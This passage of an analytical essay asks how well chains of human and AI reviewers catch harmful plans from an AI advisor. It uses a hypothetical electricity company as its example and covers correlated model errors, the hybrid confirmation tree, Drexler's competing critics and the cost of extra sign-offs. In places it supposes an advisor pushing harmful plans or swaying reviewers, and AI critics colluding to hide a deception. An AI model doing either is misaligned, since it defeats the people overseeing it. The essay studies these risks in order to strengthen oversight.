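Suppose ten AI reviewers each approve half of all harmful plans. If the correlation between their hidden scores is 0.60, Li and Hai's model implies that all ten will approve about 13 per cent of these plans, roughly the same share as three independent reviewers would. Ten copies of one model would all approve about half of the plans, no better than a single copy. These correlations come from models checking short test items, so they might be different for a long business proposal.

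Another experiment gives a similar result more directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether the second follows from the first. There were 1,000 pairs, and for each one the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes with a standard formula from survey statistics:

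effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation].

For *k* = 9 this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models to the panel can never raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Human annotators did better by the same measure, scoring between 4.0 and 5.8 on three sets of questions.

This formula describes how much a panel gains from pooling votes, not how hard it is to get past every member, but Kohli's data also allow an estimate of the second. An average model was wrong about 32 per cent of the time, and all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Nine independent models with the same error rates would, on average, all be wrong on far less than one pair. By the measure used for approval chains, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones (log 0.051 / log 0.325). Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of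 the "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions.

More capable models may not solve the problem. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites research in which models' errors grew more alike as the models became more capable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right less often than the best single model (84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent).

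The Colombian results look better for an approval chain than for a vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so if a single objection could stop an answer, some model would usually be able to object to a wrong one. But the same rule would also stop many correct answers, because at least one of the 15 models is often wrong.

Managers might be able to spot correlated reviewers by how rarely they disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same to its user whether every member is right or every member is wrong. But if ten independent advisers are each right nine times in ten, at least one will dissent on about 65 per cent of yes-or-no questions. A panel that almost never disagrees is therefore either answering easy questions or making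 mistakes together. Managers could apply the same test to ten departments that have all approved every proposal for years, although the proposals might just have been good.

Suppose the electricity company gives all ten reviewers the same AI checker. Unlike the advisor, the checker sometimes recommends refusal, so it is an opinion leader in the original sense. Suppose it approves 11 per cent of harmful plans, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's automatic check let through. Each reviewer follows the checker nine times in ten and otherwise judges independently of it. The table shows the chance that a harmful plan passes all ten reviewers.

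| Each reviewer's approval probability when judging alone | No checker | Shared checker that approves 11% of harmful plans | Shared checker that approves all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 7% | 60% |
| 0.93 | 48% | 10% | 93% |

A good shared checker makes lenient reviewers much safer, but it makes previously independent strict reviewers much less safe, because it replaces ten separate judgements with something close to one. The last column shows what could happen if the checker were a copy of the advisor. The checker might approve nearly every plan it saw, because the advisor would already have recommended them all. Li and Hai's results for repeated runs make this a realistic worry, but they asked each model the same question every time, and a copy told to look for dangers may notice things the advisor did not mention.

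### AI errors and human forecasters

If AI advice makes people's errors more alike, the effect might show up where many people have access to the same few systems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for it on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

Spiro first asked three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are practically a single oracle, and notes that the correlation for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

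The figure of 0.77 is weaker evidence than it seems. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Any two forecasters' errors are therefore partly the same, because both include the same outcome. If half of the events happened, two people who picked every forecast at random between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The models were much more accurate than random guessers, but the correlation alone can't show that they reason alike. The experiments by Kohli and by Li and Hai don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of whether models reason alike.

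Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the end of October 2022 and February 2023 or soon after, the Metaculus forecasts moved slightly towards the answers the three models later gave. But the forecasts also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for this, Spiro detected no influence from the models.

This is a weak test. By Spiro's own calculation, it had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. Few forecasters can have relied on ChatGPT within three months of its release, and the models Spiro tested did not exist yet. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model, since their average squared error was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161. A finance director who reads a technical proposal about substations has more reason to defer, because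 the advisor may well know more about it than she does.

Spiro also compared the topics on which people's and models' answers tended to be too high or too low. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar across five topics, with a correlation of 0.87. Five topics are too few for much confidence, but it is plausible, as Spiro argues, that the models picked up human biases by learning from what people had written.

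If so, a reviewer can share the advisor's mistakes without having consulted it. In the opinion-leader model, a reviewer who does not defer judges independently. But if most engineers underestimate how long it takes to restart a network by hand, and the advisor has learned to do the same from their reports, an engineer who ignores the advisor and works out the answer herself may still arrive at the same figure.

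## Making reviewers more independent, and what approval chains cost

Defenders of the argument that many approvals limit an AI advisor can reply that a company can make its reviewers more independent. If reviewers make the same mistakes because they read the same file, consult the same AI or see each other's verdicts, the company can change all three. But each change removes only one source of correlation, and making the chain harder for harmful plans to pass usually makes it harder for good plans too.

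### Records the advisor did not write

A second source of evidence can make up for a misleading file, but extra jurors in Dietrich and List's jury model can't, because they all read the same file. Suppose five of the electricity company's reviewers work from the advisor's file, and the other five from the company's own maintenance logs and restart drills. As in the earlier example, each source makes one harmful plan in ten look safe and one sound plan in ten look harmful, and each reviewer reads her source correctly nine times in ten.

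If the two sources mislead independently, all ten reviewers approve a harmful plan about once in 290 tries, compared with once in 29 when they share a file. The share of sound plans that pass falls only from 31 to 28 per cent. Ten approvals now multiply the odds that a plan is safe by 81 instead of nine. Even if the advisor could make all its own files reassuring, a harmful plan would pass only about once in 29 tries, because the logs would usually reveal the harm.

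These gains depend on the advisor having no influence over the second source. If it chooses which logs the reviewers see, or summarises them, the company is close to having one file again. Records also lack information about things nobody has tested, so if the company hasn't restarted its network by hand for 20 years, its logs will contain little about how long that would take. And records help only if reviewers consult them; Citibank's manual did not prevent its mistaken payment.

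### Judging before hearing the advice

A reviewer who records her verdict before she sees the AI's recommendation or her colleagues' decisions can't have copied them. This prevents deference and cascades, at least in her first verdict.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a strict version of this idea called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, also judging without the AI's help, decides. The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises one person, who makes the decision. They calculated how the tree would have performed using ten existing datasets, rather than running it with live participants. The datasets contained 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos.

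The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. Its advantage came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, people who received the AI's advice accepted it only 34 per cent of the time, whereas the second person in the tree reached the correct answer 71 per cent of the time. Such cases were common because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time overall.

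When the AI was wrong, as it is when it recommends a harmful plan, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who received advice. People who had reached the right answer kept it 80 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted them. When the tree sent such a disagreement to a second person, that person chose the right answer only 47 per cent of the time.

Deference can't explain this result, because the second person never saw the AI's answer. The cases the AI got wrong were presumably also hard for people. So keeping judgements separate doesn't guarantee that they are statistically independent. Knight and Leveson's students likewise made similar programming errors without talking to each other.

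An approval chain should also not copy the tree's way of settling disagreements. Suppose the advisor always supports its own plan, and each of two people approves it half the time. In the tree, the plan passes if either person approves it, which happens 75 per cent of the time. In an approval chain, the first person's refusal would be final. The company can have reviewers judge the plan separately, as in the tree, and still let any one of them reject it.

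An organization that has reviewers record their verdicts before they read the AI's recommendation has to decide what those verdicts are for. If reviewers can quietly change them afterward, recording them first helps only as far as reviewers stick to them.

### Several advisors for each reviewer

A company can also use AI systems from different developers, so that one system's mistake doesn't reach everyone. In Li and Hai's experiment, errors from models of different families were less similar than errors from repeated runs of one model, but still correlated. How much this helps depends partly on what people do when several AIs advise them.

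In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people in an online experiment to make 50 predictions each. Depending on the group, they predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They made a first prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs with written explanations, and made a final prediction. Each AI was right in exactly 70 per cent of cases. People were right about 64 per cent of the time before they saw advice.

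In two of the three tasks, three AIs helped people more than one AI did. In the income task, for example, people's final accuracy was 73.7 per cent with three AIs and 70.6 per cent with one. Five AIs were not clearly better than one in any task.

The most important cases for an approval chain are those where the person was right at first and most of the AIs were wrong. The table shows how often people kept their correct answer.

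| Task | One AI, wrong | Three AIs, all wrong | Three AIs, two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 73% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 56% | 32% | 65% |

Three AIs that made the same mistake led people to abandon more correct answers than a single mistaken AI did. But when one of the three disagreed with the other two, people kept their correct answers about as often as with one AI, or slightly more often. With five AIs, a single dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer in two of the tasks, but Tsuchiya and Baba could not establish that it helped people keep correct answers.

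Suppose ten reviewers must all approve a plan. Each would initially refuse half of all harmful plans, then keep or drop a refusal at the rates from the dating task. If they decide independently, a harmful plan would pass 0.1 per cent of the time without any advice, 3.7 per cent when each reviewer hears one AI that supports it, 17 per cent when each hears three that all support it, and 2 per cent when one of the three opposes it.

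The experiment can't show how much commercial AI systems differ, and its participants had no professional responsibility for the outcome. Its "AIs" were simple decision trees, all from one statistical model trained on the same 500 examples, and a language model wrote their explanations. But their similarity makes the result more worrying, because people gave a lot of weight to agreement among advisors that had learned from the same data.

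Giving each department a different AI may therefore be safer than giving every department the same three. If the systems disagree, the departments will start from different advice, and one refusal is enough to stop the plan. If the systems all make the same mistake, each reviewer will at least get it from one system instead of three.

### Drexler's competing systems

Drexler would go further and make AI systems compete. In his essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of his 2019 report, some systems propose plans and others look for faults in them. People choose among the plans, helped by other systems that compete to identify problems. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in steps, and other systems check the work and report to people.

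Drexler answers the usual objection, that the systems might secretly cooperate against the people they advise, by arguing that developers can make such collusion very difficult. He doesn't assume that any individual system is trustworthy. Collusion is easiest for a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. It is much harder for many systems with different training, knowledge and aims, especially if they can exchange little information, make one-off decisions and know little about their wider situation. It is harder still if any one of them can ruin the deception by exposing it.

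At the electricity company, this might mean asking several outside systems to check whether the network could restart after the reorganisation. Their developers would have rewarded them for finding faults, and they would not know which system had written the plan. Drexler thinks such arrangements are practical because organisations have other reasons to want them. Varied proposals and critics tend to produce better answers even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

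Drexler's argument resembles the argument from many approvals. If 20 AI critics would each keep quiet about a deception with probability 0.9, and they decide independently, all 20 keep quiet only 12 per cent of the time. But some people who dispute his argument doubt that the decisions would be independent. They argue that if every system would gain from cooperating, sufficiently capable ones might cooperate without communicating, because each could work out what the others would do. Drexler's conditions make this harder, but nobody has shown that those conditions would hold for systems far more capable than people. The objection is much less serious for systems that can't predict each other so well.

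Systems can also fail together without colluding, if they all learned the same mistake from the same engineering reports. Limiting communication doesn't help, because the critics had the error before they reviewed the plan. Different training might help, but the error correlations between models from different developers suggest that buying from several suppliers does not provide nearly enough variety by itself. Measured test results from the substations would protect better than adding a twenty-first critic.

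Some evidence suggests that AI systems add more variety than extra people do. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, cite research in which people's decisions resembled other people's more than a machine's. In their own analysis of six datasets, the hybrid confirmation tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among three people. Its advantage shrank as human and machine decisions became more alike. An AI that judges a plan separately could therefore be a useful additional reviewer, as long as it isn't a copy of the advisor.

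When there are many independent critics, they rarely all agree, which creates a different problem. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that in a panel of 20 independent advisers who are each right nine times in ten, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers disagree with the rest about 61 per cent of the time. If any one of them could block a plan, the panel would block 88 per cent of sound plans. So somebody has to decide which objections are serious, and a persuasive AI advisor could try to influence that person.

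### A reviewer chosen for strictness

The company could instead choose one reviewer who refuses more often and leave the others as they are. This doesn't make the reviewers more independent, but the share of plans that pass still can't exceed the share the strictest reviewer approves.

The company needs a reviewer who can tell good plans from harmful ones, and strictness alone doesn't show that she can. A reviewer who refused four plans in five at random would keep the share of harmful plans that pass to at most 20 per cent, but she would also stop 80 per cent of the good ones. *Beyond AI advice* shows how much the second person's accuracy matters in a hybrid confirmation tree. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. The tree was 6 to 17 points more accurate than giving the first person AI advice when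 the second person came from the top third, and 1 to 3 points less accurate when the second person came from the bottom third.

Skilled people are scarce, which is a good reason to send them only the cases that others find difficult, but an advisor's most dangerous plan may not be among those cases. If the head of grid operations sees only plans that have already caused disagreement, she will never see a reorganisation that everyone else regards as routine. To avoid this, the company would have to send her every plan that affects its ability to restore power.

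A machine could also be the strict reviewer. Berger and colleagues point out that developers can adjust which kind of error a model makes more often, which is hard to do with a person. For example, an AI checker could reject any plan that doesn't cite a successful restart test. But if a manager can overrule the checker, the limit depends on how often she does.

### When everyone agrees

Under ancient Jewish law, a court of 23 judges tried ordinary capital cases. If all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show how such a rule could make sense, since complete agreement can be a sign that something has gone wrong with the whole process.

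Their main example is a police line-up. Suppose the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. In a fair line-up, each witness identifies a guilty suspect with probability 0.52 and an innocent one with probability 0.133. These figures come from earlier experiments with staged crimes. But one line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description. Each witness then picks the suspect with probability 0.9, whether or not he is guilty.

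If *n* witnesses all identify the suspect, there are two ways this could have happened with a guilty suspect and two with an innocent one:

guilty: *G* = 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.52ⁿ

innocent: *I* = 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.133ⁿ.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt is then *G*/(*G* + *I*).

With three witnesses, *G* is about 0.0073 + 0.1392 = 0.1465, and *I* is about 0.0073 + 0.0023 = 0.0096, so the probability of guilt is 0.1465/0.1561, or 94 per cent. With ten witnesses, *G* is about 0.0035 + 0.0014 = 0.0049, and *I* is about 0.0035, so the probability of guilt falls to about 59 per cent.

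Seven more identifications have made the suspect look much less guilty. In a fair line-up, witnesses miss a guilty person almost half the time, so ten witnesses would all identify him only about once in 700 tries. A biased line-up is rare, but it produces ten identifications about 35 per cent of the time. After ten identifications, a biased line-up is the more likely explanation, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt. In this example, the probability of guilt never reaches 95 per cent, however many witnesses agree, and with 23 it is barely above one half.

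A similar calculation applies to the electricity company. Suppose each reviewer normally approves a safe plan with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.5. But one file in 100 is so persuasive that each reviewer approves it with probability 0.95, whether the plan is safe or harmful. Without the persuasive files, ten approvals would multiply the odds that a plan is safe by 357. With them, ten approvals multiply the odds by about 50. This multiplier peaks at 11 approvals, after which each further approval makes the plan slightly less likely to be safe.

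The company can't simply adopt the ancient rule, because every plan that passes an approval chain has unanimous approval. It can instead look at the verdicts that reviewers record before they hear from anyone else. If each reviewer would object to one sound plan in ten, ten independent reviewers should raise at least one objection to about 65 per cent of sound plans. If they almost never object, they may be making the same mistake. Sasahara and colleagues call such a shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit", and caution that easy questions, or reviewers with different levels of accuracy, can also produce one. The managers would have to rule out these explanations before concluding that their reviewers are not independent.

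### What ten sign-offs do to good plans

An approval chain that stopped every plan would be safe but useless. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure affects two kinds of error, rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. It compares a hierarchy, in which every evaluator must approve a project, with a polyarchy, in which any one evaluator can approve it. An approval chain is a hierarchy in this sense. A start-up seeking money from several investors faces something closer to a polyarchy, since it may need only one of them to say yes.

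If *n* evaluators decide independently and each approves with probability *p*, then

P(hierarchy accepts) = *p*ⁿ

P(polyarchy accepts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table compares the two, again using approval probabilities of 0.9 for good plans and 0.5 for bad ones.

| Reviewers | Good plans, all must approve | Bad plans, all must approve | Good plans, any one may approve | Bad plans, any one may approve |
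|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 12.5% | 99.9% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% | Nearly 100% | 99.9% |

Requiring ten sign-offs stops almost every bad plan, but also about two thirds of the good ones. Requiring only three lets through more than twice as many good plans, but also 128 times as many bad ones. Which chain is better depends on how common bad plans are and how much harm they do.

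Suppose one plan in 100 is bad, and a bad plan does 100 times as much harm as a good plan does good. The value of a chain with *n* reviewers, measured in good plans, is then

0.99 × 0.9ⁿ − 0.01 × 100 × 0.5ⁿ.

This is highest for three reviewers. If a bad plan does 1,000 times as much harm as a good plan does good, seven reviewers are best. Ten are best only if the ratio is between about 3,900 and 7,100. A plan that leaves a region without electricity might well be that harmful compared with an ordinary saving, but most plans a company reviews are not. Long chains are therefore best reserved for decisions that could do exceptional damage.

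This calculation leaves out the cost of reviewers' time. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz also considered the cost of evaluating projects and asked how large each kind of organisation should be. Some measures that make reviewers more independent raise this cost. For example, a finance director who looks through maintenance logs needs much longer than one who reads the advisor's summary.

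Making reviewers more independent also leads them to reject more good plans in total. Correlated reviewers tend to object to the same good plans, so more of the others get through. In the Beta model used earlier, with a correlation of one third, ten reviewers pass about 66 per cent of good plans and 9 per cent of bad ones. Making the same reviewers fully independent would reduce these figures to 35 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The company would be much safer, but it would reject nearly twice as many good plans.

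### Why chains become shorter or laxer

People notice these failures much more than the harm a chain prevents, because managers complain when their sensible proposals fail, whereas no one sees a blackout that was prevented. If bad plans are rare, most refusals are mistakes. For example, if one plan in 100 is bad, and a reviewer refuses half of the bad plans and a tenth of the good ones, about 95 per cent of the plans she refuses are good. Her colleagues could reasonably see her as an obstacle, even though she is reviewing plans exactly as the chain requires.

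The company can respond by removing sign-offs, or the reviewers can start approving plans out of habit. Suppose the managers expect 90 per cent of good plans to pass all ten sign-offs. If the reviewers don't get better at judging plans, they can meet this target only if each approves about nine plans in ten without reading them. Together, they would then pass 58 per cent of bad plans. A single reviewer who read every plan would pass just as many good plans but only 50 per cent of the bad ones.

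Both responses occurred with Anthropic's Claude Code. Users approved nearly every permission request, and the company then made an automatic check the default. The change was probably an improvement, because the check blocked far more planted dangerous commands than people did, but it also removed most human sign-offs.

Research on combining people with AI can encourage shorter chains too. Berger and colleagues say an advantage of the hybrid confirmation tree is that it needs 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements than a majority vote among three people. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a medical image, but if the AI itself proposed the plan under review, one person's agreement could end the review.

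Removing sign-offs does less harm if the remaining reviewers are more independent. Four fully independent reviewers would pass about 66 per cent of good plans, the same share as ten reviewers with a correlation of one third, and 6 per cent of bad plans, compared with 9 per cent for the ten. The electricity company could therefore shorten its process and make it slightly safer without rejecting more good plans. But this assumes that all the reviewers are equally good at recognising danger. If the company shortened the chain by dropping engineering and grid operations because they refuse the most plans, it would lose the two departments most likely to notice that nobody could restart the network.
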